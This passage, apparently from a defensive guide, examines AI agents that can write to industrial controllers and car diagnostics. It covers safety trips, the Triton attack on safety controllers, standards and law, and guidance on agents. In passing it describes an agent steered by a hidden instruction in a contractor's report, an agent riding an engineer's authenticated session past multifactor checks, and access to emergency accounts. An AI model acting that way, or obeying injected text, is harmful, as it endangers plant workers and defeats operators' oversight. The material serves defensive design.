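A safety system has its own controller, sensors and means of stopping the equipment. When a reading reaches a fixed limit, the system shuts the process down, for example by cutting power to a motor or closing a fuel valve. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that safety controllers usually act on the equipment in a way that prevents the normal controls from continuing to run. Once a motor's power is cut, an agent's requests for full speed have no effect.

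Engineers design these systems so that most faults also lead to a stop. The outputs can go to a safe position if the processors fail or, in some designs, if the power goes out. A Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares their results. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This works well against random faults but not against a malicious program, because all three processors would run it.

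How much a second controller helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose the normal controls let the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide about once in 1,000 years, but an attacker who can reach both controllers can cause both failures at the same time.

According to Dragos, many owners still connect both controllers to one network because it saves wiring and shows the safety readings on the operators' normal screens. An agent's tool server on that network could then also send messages to the safety controller, by mistake or under an attacker's control.

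A firewall that passes only reads is safer, and a completely separate network is safer still. The firewall means an engineer has to walk to the safety workstation to change the program, but that should rarely be necessary. Full separation also stops the normal controls from using the safety sensors' readings. A one-way link out of the safety system keeps those readings available and lets an agent compare them with the PLC's sensor readings, without giving it any way to change the trip.

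### What Triton showed in 2017

Attackers have reached a real safety system at least once. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved through the office and control networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East to its Triconex safety controllers. They then installed malware called Triton, or Trisis, which let them operate the controllers remotely. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

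The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of one of the institute's employees, which alleges that the attackers wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. The FBI blames bugs in the malware, so the plant was partly lucky. More careful attackers might have left the controllers running with the protection disabled.

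Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the attackers were still installing software to steal passwords several weeks after the first shutdown. Staff should therefore treat an unexplained trip as a possible sign of an intrusion, even if the equipment restarts normally.

The controller's mode switch might have prevented the Triton attack. It was in the program position while the plant was running, and Dragos says the attack would have failed with the switch in RUN. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis of the malware, adds that once Triton had altered a controller's memory, the controller accepted the attackers' commands in any switch position. The switch protects a controller only if it is in RUN before the attack, because turning it back afterwards doesn't remove the malware.

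Disabling a safety system leads to an accident only if the process also becomes dangerous and any remaining protection, such as a relief valve, fails or is inadequate. Dragos and CISA both make versions of this point. In a plant with an agent, therefore, no single intruder should ever be able to reach both the agent's write access and the safety controller.

The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, locked cabinets, regular checks on who holds the keys, and one-way gateways for programs that need safety data. It also says the workstation used to program the safety system should never connect to any other network.

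### An overpressure that every software check allows

Suppose a factory keeps compressed air at 7 bar in a 5-cubic-metre tank built for at most 10 bar. At full output the compressor delivers 10 cubic metres of air a minute, measured at atmospheric pressure, and the production line uses 8. An agent predicts that demand will rise after lunch and requests full output.

Suppose an agent sends a command to a compressor system. Its task allows it to use the tool, the value is in range, and the change is gradual. The outlet valve is open, the pressure reads 7 bar, the operator approves, and every credential and signature is valid. But dirt has blocked the narrow tube to the pressure sensor and trapped air at 7 bar inside it, so the reading no longer changes. The PLC would normally slow the compressor at 7.5 bar, but it uses the same sensor, so it can't detect when the pressure reaches that level.

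Raising the pressure by one bar takes about 5 cubic metres of air, and the tank gains 2 a minute, so the pressure rises by:

2 / 5 = 0.4 bar a minute

| Time | Real pressure | Reading at the PLC and agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 7 bar | 7 bar | The compressor goes to full output |
| 5 minutes | 9 bar | 7 bar | The safety controller, which has its own sensor, cuts the motor's power |
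| 7.5 minutes, if the trip fails | 10 bar | 7 bar | The relief valve opens |

The trip keeps the tank's pressure within its limit, and the relief valve is the backup if the trip fails. The valve must be able to release all 10 cubic metres of air a minute that the compressor delivers, since the production line might stop using air altogether. If the factory later installs a compressor that delivers 15 cubic metres a minute and keeps the old valve, the pressure could keep rising even with the valve open.

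The trip doesn't prevent the loss of the afternoon's production. If the line needs at least 6 bar, the tank holds enough air for just under two minutes, and then the line stops until somebody finds the blocked tube. A shutdown may be all an attacker wants. Dragos considered it the most likely result of an attack on a safety system, because causing a shutdown takes much less knowledge of the plant than causing physical damage.

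Repeated trips also wear out equipment. If this trip reset itself at 8 bar, the line would bring the pressure down from 9 bar to 8 in about 38 seconds, and the compressor would take two and a half minutes to raise it back to 9. The motor would start about 19 times an hour, far more than many large motors can take. A person should therefore have to reset the trip at the cabinet, and the agent should have no command that resets it.

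The trip does not act below 9 bar, so even when the sensor works, an agent could swing the pressure between 6 and 8.9 bar about every nine minutes, or 58,000 times a year. Each swing stays within the limit, but together they slowly weaken the tank's welds. A daily cap on setpoint changes, written into the PLC's program, would prevent most of this wear.

### What an agent can still do within hard limits

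Owners can reasonably object that such limits remove much of an agent's value. An agent behind a one-way link can't slow a pump, and an agent can't load a program it has written while the PLC is in RUN. At an unstaffed pumping station, there may be nobody to act on its advice. The loss is greatest where the process changes within minutes.

AI agents can do plenty of useful work without write access. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional plant that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent. That gives a technician ample time to act, so the plant would lose very little by using a one-way link. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and in their principle on failsafe practices they call for ways to bypass or replace an AI system that fails.

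Advice can still cause harm if hostile text leads the agent to recommend a bad setpoint and a busy operator types it in. But the operator has a chance to notice the mistake, and an attacker who takes over the agent's server can't send the command directly.

Where advice from the agent is too slow, the owner can let it write values within a narrow range. The factory's agent might be allowed to set the target pressure between 6.5 and 7.5 bar, with the PLC's program rejecting any other value. With the switch in RUN and the key removed, the agent can't change that rule. It could still lower the pressure overnight to save electricity, which may be most of what the owner wanted. The range wouldn't protect against the blocked sensor, so the tank still needs its trip and its relief valve.

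A read-only period is also the safest way to find out whether an agent should have write access. The test of about 3,000 error-free decisions, which would show an error rate below one in 1,000, takes 60 days at 50 recommendations a day. The agent doesn't have to move any valves, and engineers can compare its advice with what the operators did and how the process responded. If the record is good, the owner can give the agent write access to one setpoint and keep the rest read-only. The 60 days should include a start-up, a sensor fault and a few difficult nights, because 3,000 easy decisions in a quiet summer would be little evidence of how the agent handles hard ones.

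## Standards, regulations and official guidance

Owners can choose whether to apply most of the limits described so far. The laws on control equipment mainly bind its manufacturers. Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer contract requires them, and official guidance is binding only when a government orders its own departments to follow it. Most of the standards predate AI agents, so they cover an agent's tool server only if it fits an older category, such as a diagnostic tool, a software product or part of a machine.

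### Vehicles and diagnostic tools

SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the J standards below, and ISO both issue voluntary standards. In countries that apply the two UN regulations, a carmaker must meet them to get type approval, the official permission to sell a model. In the EU, they have covered all new cars since July 2024.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Mandatory? | What it means for a tool that writes |
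|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J2534 (part 1 revised in 2022) | Makers of workshop interfaces | Indirectly, through US emissions rules and EU repair rules | Gives workshop programs a common way to reprogram ECUs |
| SAE J3005-2 (2020) | Makers of devices left in the diagnostic port | No | The device should keep strangers from reaching the car through it |
| SAE J3138 (2018, revised in 2022) | Carmakers | No | The car should stay safe even if the connected device is compromised |
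| ISO 14229-1 (2020) | Carmakers and toolmakers | No | Defines the UDS requests and a service for authenticating the tool |
| SOVD (2022) | Carmakers and toolmakers | No | The tool needs permissions, which the carmaker defines |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Carmakers and suppliers | No, but many use it to show that they meet UN Regulation 155 | Makers must analyse threats to the interfaces a tool uses |
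| UN Regulation 155 (2021) | Carmakers | Yes, where a country applies it | The car needs security controls on its external interfaces |
| UN Regulation 156 (2021) | Carmakers | Yes, where a country applies it | The carmaker must protect software updates from tampering |

None of these editions has a rule for AI agents. All of them appeared before Anthropic released MCP in 2024.

J2534 defines the commands that pass between a program on a workshop's computer and the interface plugged into the car. It lets an independent workshop install a carmaker's firmware without buying that brand's interface. An agent's tool server could use the interface's driver in the same way. The standard doesn't restrict what the program sends, so the car's electronic control unit (ECU) has to reject bad requests itself.

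J3138 recommends that carmakers assume a device in the diagnostic port may be hostile and limit the diagnostic services that could make driving unsafe, while J3005-2 recommends that device makers make their products hard to hijack. A hobby dongle such as castlebbs's meets J3005-2 only if its developer chooses to, and a revision of J3138 does not protect cars already on the road.

ISO 14229 includes the certificate-based login described in the section on authentication, but the carmaker decides which requests need it. One car can therefore let anybody clear its fault codes while another requires a certificate first, and both conform to the standard.

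In 2022 ASAM, an association of carmakers and suppliers, released service-oriented vehicle diagnostics (SOVD), a standard that could change how agents work with cars. ISO has taken it up as ISO 17978. A diagnostic tool sends the car ordinary web requests that name a component and a function, and the car can list the functions it offers, which makes SOVD close to an intent-level tool. A diagnostic tool can also lock a component so that no other tool changes it at the same time. But language models handle web interfaces well, so SOVD will probably make agents easier to connect. Security will then depend heavily on how narrowly the carmaker defines each permission.

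ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a process rather than specific protections. A carmaker has to identify what could go wrong, estimate the risk and decide how to treat it, from the car's design until support for it ends. The analysis may include systems outside the car, but the standard doesn't cover their design. A driver's phone running an agent therefore counts as a possible source of hostile messages, but the standard sets no requirements for the agent's developer.

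UN Regulation 155 lists dongles plugged into the diagnostic port among the attack routes that carmakers must consider. Carmakers must also monitor their cars for attacks after selling them and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires them to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates. Neither regulation binds the dongle's maker or the driver who plugs it in, and neither applies in the United States. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, publishes voluntary cybersecurity practices for carmakers.

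### The dispute over diagnostic access

A carmaker that locks the diagnostic port protects the car from hijacked dongles but also decides who can repair the car. Carmakers usually have a commercial interest in that decision, because their franchised dealers compete with independent workshops.

EU Regulation 2018/858, the law on type approval, makes the diagnostic port mandatory, as Gesteira-Miñarro and colleagues note. It also requires carmakers to give independent operators unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory access to diagnostic and repair information. While the car is moving, the carmaker must make the data stream available only for reading. This is the clearest line between reading and writing in any of the vehicle rules, but it limits what the carmaker must offer and doesn't forbid a tool from writing.

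The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as Case C-296/22. Fiat Chrysler's Italian company had fitted gateways that blocked write access through the port unless the repairer registered, logged in to a server the carmaker had chosen, paid for a subscription and used an approved tool with an internet connection. ATU, a German workshop chain, and Carglass, which replaces windscreens, sued in Cologne. Both companies need write access for their ordinary work. After fitting a new windscreen, for example, a workshop often has to recalibrate the camera behind it.

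Fiat Chrysler defended the conditions as security measures. It argued that an open port would let any compromised device send dangerous commands, and that UN Regulation 155 obliges carmakers to protect their cars. The repairers replied that the conditions cost them money, took up their time and let a competitor control their access.

On 5 October 2023, the court ruled for the repairers. It held that a carmaker may not impose conditions on read or write access beyond those in Regulation 2018/858. The court didn't accept Regulation 155 as a justification, because that regulation leaves other laws on access to vehicles intact.

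Carmakers can still use secure gateways under the judgment, but they can't impose access conditions of their own. EU lawmakers remain free to add conditions, and had already done so for anti-theft functions such as programming keys, where an accredited body vets the repairer under a scheme called SERMI. A similar arrangement for other writes would answer the repairers' main objection, because a neutral body would decide who gets access.

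Independent operators, including repairers, toolmakers and roadside assistance companies, have the right of access. A company that builds a diagnostic agent for workshops could plausibly claim this right, but a driver with a hobby dongle would have a weaker case.

The United States has had a similar dispute about remote access. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law that gives owners and independent repairers access to carmakers' telematics systems, including the ability to send commands needed for repairs. In June 2023, NHTSA warned that an attacker could use such remote access to command steering or brakes. Two months later, it accepted that carmakers could comply by using a short-range wireless connection instead. The short range keeps out distant attackers, but an agent that works through a dongle in the car is within range. A federal judge dismissed the carmakers' lawsuit against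 the law in February 2025.

Locked gateways protect well against an unauthenticated dongle but much less well against an AI agent using an authenticated tool, because the gateway accepts the tool's requests regardless of who approved the tool. Limits inside the ECU, such as blocking actuator tests while the car is moving, protect against both without requiring anyone to decide which workshops may compete.

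### Industrial standards and EU product law

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Mandatory? | What it requires of a tool that writes | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 (a series, with parts from 2013 to 2024) | Plant owners, integrators and equipment makers | Only if a contract or regulator demands it | Identity and permission checks that grow stricter with the security level | No rule for agents |
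| NIST SP 800-82, revision 3 (2023) | OT owners | No, though US federal agencies use it to apply their mandatory controls to OT | Recommends least privilege, segmentation and control over changes | Predates MCP |
| IEC 61511-1 (2016, amended in 2017) | Process plants with safety systems | Not by itself, but regulators often treat it as good practice | Security assessment of the safety system and control over changes to it | No rule for agents |
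| Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230 | Makers of machinery sold in the EU | From 20 January 2027 | A connected or remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation | Covers machines with self-evolving behaviour |
| Cyber Resilience Act, (EU) 2024/2847 | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Protection of commands, programs and settings from unauthorised changes | Mentions high-risk AI systems |
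| AI Act, (EU) 2024/1689 | Providers and users of AI systems | Duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet | Logs, human oversight and robustness, for high-risk systems | Throughout |

Laws that bind plant operators are less specific about equipment. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires utilities and many other organisations to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Electricity companies in the US must follow the NERC CIP standards for the high-voltage grid, which cover remote access and configuration changes. Neither has special rules for AI agents.

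**IEC 62443** divides a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the controlled connections between them). In the tank example, the PLC and its pump could form one zone and the agent's tool server another, with a single conduit that allows writes to one setpoint. The owner assesses the risk and sets a target security level for each zone and conduit. Part 3-3 (2013) lists what a system must be able to do at each level.

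| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Requirement for software that sends commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody deliberate, only casual or accidental misuse | None on identity; the system checks only human users |
| 2 | Someone with simple means and few resources | The system authenticates software and enforces its permissions |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems | The system identifies each program individually |
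| 4 | The same kind of attacker with extensive resources | The system can also require two approvals for an action with serious consequences |

A plant can therefore meet level 1 with a tool server that never proves its identity. At level 3, the agent's tool server would need its own identity, as the section on authentication recommends. The standard warns against using the dual approval at level 4 where someone must act immediately.

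The security levels in IEC 62443 describe an attacker's strength, so they are a poor measure of protection against mistakes. An authenticated agent that sends a permitted but wrong speed violates no requirement at any level. Part 3-3 does require a control system to validate the content of its inputs, which can catch an impossible value.

**IEC 61511** is more useful against mistakes, because it limits how much protection an owner may claim from ordinary controls. Suppose pressure in a vessel would rise dangerously once in ten years. An owner who counts the ordinary control system as protection may assume at most a tenfold improvement, or one dangerous event in 100 years, and only if that system didn't cause the rise. Adding an excellent agent to the ordinary controls doesn't change the limit. A safety system at the standard's second integrity level reduces the risk by a factor of 100 to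 1,000:

10 × 100 = 1,000 years

10 × 1,000 = 10,000 years

The owner must demonstrate that reduction with failure data and regular tests. The calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so the 2016 edition added a security risk assessment.

**The Machinery Regulation** comes closest to regulating an agent's connection to a machine, but it binds the machine's maker. The maker must ensure that connecting another device, or a remote device that communicates with the machine, does not create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in safety-critical software and keep a record of new safety software for five years after it is loaded. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, the maker must keep it within its defined task and range of movement. A language model that doesn't learn while it operates might not count as self-evolving, so an agent that sends commands to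 a conventional robot may fall outside that last requirement.

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer, so an owner can take on a manufacturer's duties without intending to. A physical or digital change can be a substantial modification if the original manufacturer didn't foresee it and it adds a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective devices tied into the safety controls. Letting an agent adjust a compressor's setpoint between 6.5 and 7.5 bar probably wouldn't qualify, but letting it move a robot in an area where people work might.

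**The Cyber Resilience Act** could apply to the tool server itself, because a tool server sold in the EU is a software product. The act requires secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Manufacturers must already send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The insurance dongles of 2015, which shared an administrator key, would be unlikely to meet the act's security requirements.

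The act excludes vehicles already covered by the type-approval rules on cybersecurity, though it probably does cover add-on dongles. It also exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Many of the tool servers for PLCs and SCADA systems come from individual developers who publish them for free, so the least-tested servers may not be subject to any legal requirements.

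**The AI Act** treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in road traffic management. Safety components include those whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that controls a water utility's pumps could therefore qualify, while one that only summarises maintenance reports probably wouldn't. This category doesn't cover an agent that runs a factory's compressor, because it isn't part of critical infrastructure. Cars are mostly outside the act's direct requirements, but the EU intends to take those requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules.

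### What MCP requires and what it recommends

MCP is a technical specification, and no authority checks whether developers follow it. The November 2025 edition uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations.

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| The server validates inputs, controls access, limits the rate of calls and cleans its outputs | Required |
| The agent's program distrusts tool labels unless it trusts the server | Required |
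| The user confirms sensitive operations | Recommended |
| The user can see a call's inputs before the program sends it | Recommended |
| The agent's program logs tool calls | Recommended |
| The server asks the agent's program for authorisation | Optional |
| A web server that uses authorisation accepts only access tokens issued for that server | Required |

The introduction to the MCP specification states that a program must obtain the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, but "must" is in lower case and so carries no formal obligation. The specification also states that the protocol can't enforce its security principles, and its detailed rules for tools only recommend a confirmation. A developer who reads the introduction could wrongly believe that every MCP product asks for confirmation before it starts a pump.

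Authorisation is optional in MCP because the protocol also connects programs on the same computer, where the operating system already controls access. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tool server inside a dongle or on a plant network. If a web server uses authorisation, the specification forbids it from accepting a token meant for another service and from passing on the agent's token. These rules reduce the confused-deputy risk described in the section on authentication.

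The requirement to validate input is open to interpretation. A server can meet it by checking only that a pump speed is a number, without checking that the speed is safe.

The US National Security Agency tried to fill some of these gaps with a sheet of security considerations for MCP, published on 20 May (NSA, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency warns that adoption of the protocol has outpaced the development of safeguards. The sheet is advice to users and developers and does not make any of the specification's options mandatory.

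### The December 2025 principles for AI in OT

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance that covers language models and agents on control networks, which makes it the most relevant official text for industrial plants. The guidance is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, imposes no requirements.

The guidance warns against using language models for safety decisions because they can be unreliable. A model can fabricate a plausible but false answer, and an operator who acts on it may damage equipment or stop production. The warning concerns physical safety, but the agencies don't define a safety decision. Closing a fuel valve in an emergency is clearly one. Choosing a pump speed for a tank that is 90 per cent full could also be one if the overflow would reach a walkway or an electrical cabinet. A cautious owner would therefore classify each write by its worst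 plausible effect.

For other decisions, the agencies advise owners to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, but don't rule it out. They warn that problems can grow before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They also want each plant to set performance limits below which it returns to conventional automation or manual control.

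Operators can only step in if they still know how to run the plant. CISA warns that those who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, and suggests training them to check the AI's output against vibration, temperature, voltage or what they can see and hear. For example, an operator walking past a pump running against a closed valve might notice the heat before any software does.

The guidance recommends that owners negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose any AI in a product, let owners switch the AI features off, and state whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier. Owners should test the AI first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. Logs should identify the AI separately from users and ordinary machines.

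The agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI are broadly written for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. They list three general documents on securing AI from the European standards body ETSI. None of them includes a recognised test that an agent must pass before it may write to a PLC.

### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

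Six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. It is also voluntary, but it sets stricter limits than the December principles on where agents should be used. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. On a plain reading, that excludes most writes to a pump or a brake controller.

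The two documents differ partly because they address different settings. The May guidance covers agents in IT environments and refers readers with OT to the December principles. An agent on the business network with a command path to a PLC belongs to both settings, so its owner would do best to follow the stricter advice on each point.

Much of the detail in the May guidance would suit a control network. ASD's ACSC recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval, and that high-impact actions always need it. It also recommends an approved list of tools and versions, credentials that exist only while a privileged task needs them, signatures on authorised commands, and logs that the agent can't write to.

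Another recommendation is to divide the work among agents with separate roles, such as a reader and an actuator. In the tank example, one agent could read the contractor's report but would have no tool that writes. A second agent could set the pump's speed but would receive only a pump number and a speed, not the report's text. A hidden instruction in the report could then affect the second agent only by changing those two numbers, so the usual limits would still have to apply to them.

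Two of the recommendations are poorly suited to industrial control. The guidance suggests approval by several agents for decisions with moderate stakes, but if the agents run the same model and receive the same false tank level, they will probably all approve running the pump at full speed. It also recommends that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. Stopping usually changes nothing in office work, but an agent that stops halfway through filling a tank leaves the pump running.

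ASD's ACSC describes the field's standards as immature and says that rules designed for people don't always work for agents. Until the standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and value reversibility over efficiency. On that basis, changing a setpoint is a better first task for an agent than changing a PLC program, because it is easier to undo.

### Zero-trust guidance for OT

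CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, appeared on 29 April 2026. It is meant to support US government organisations in particular, but it recommends its advice to any owner of OT. Its access rules cover people, programs and devices in general, and none are specific to AI agents.

The rule that best fits an agent is to set read and write permissions for each data tag in a PLC. All remote access should pass through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entry point and can record each session. CISA also recommends a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change, which would make an agent's class 3 writes much easier to undo.

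For changes to firmware or control logic on critical systems, the guide recommends multifactor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. In plants, the second proof is often physical presence at the equipment, for example to turn a key. This works well against an agent acting alone, but poorly if an engineer logs in with both factors and then lets the agent use the open session. To prevent that, the plant would need to require fresh proof for each change.

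CISA warns in its guide against copying office security into a plant unchanged. It says that emergency access must always work, even if it bypasses normal checks, and that an expired certificate should not stop production. An agent should not be able to use the emergency account. The guide doesn't state this explicitly, but it recommends short lifespans and strict auditing for such accounts, and storing the account's credential on a tool server would defeat both.

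The NSA followed on 8 October with a sheet on hardening critical OT. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the sheet is meant primarily for national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, and the announcement set no deadline. ExecutiveGov reports that this sheet does discuss AI, saying that it creates new risks when owners add it to OT and helps attackers work faster and at larger scale.

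Later US guidance may use the term "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. ExecutiveGov notes that the new term covers the same technologies, so a document about super intelligence may concern an ordinary agent with a tool for controlling a pump.

### Duties that no instrument yet imposes

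None of these standards, regulations or guidance documents sets the following as direct, binding requirements for every AI agent or tool server that can write to a control network.

| Missing duty | Nearest existing rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Check the equipment's state before a write | MCP requires servers to validate inputs | A valid speed for a pump whose outlet valve is closed |
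| Get a person's approval for a dangerous write | MCP and the official guidance recommend it; the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems | Systems outside the high-risk categories |
| Label tools that write truthfully | MCP tells the agent's program to distrust labels | Any consequence for a developer whose label is false |
| Send proof of the operator's request along with the command | The May guidance recommends signed commands | Any obligation, and any field for the proof in plain Modbus or CAN |
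| Pass a test on the type of equipment before writing to it | The December principles recommend testing in stages | A maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials |
| Only read while a car is moving | Regulation 2018/858 limits what carmakers must offer then | Any limit on the tool itself |
| Report harm from an agent's mistaken command | The Cyber Resilience Act covers exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Mistakes that involve no attack or security flaw |

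An owner can fill most of these gaps by contract. For example, a utility could refuse to buy a tool server that lacks state checks, and could require the agent to make 3,000 error-free recommendations in testing before its first write.

No single owner can create a duty to report mistakes. If the same tool server sends setpoints in the wrong unit to heaters in five plants, operators at each plant may record a faulty setpoint, correct it and tell nobody. The developer may never learn that the five cases have the same cause. If somebody is hurt, workplace safety law will usually require a report, but none of the instruments above requires that report to state whether an agent sent the command.
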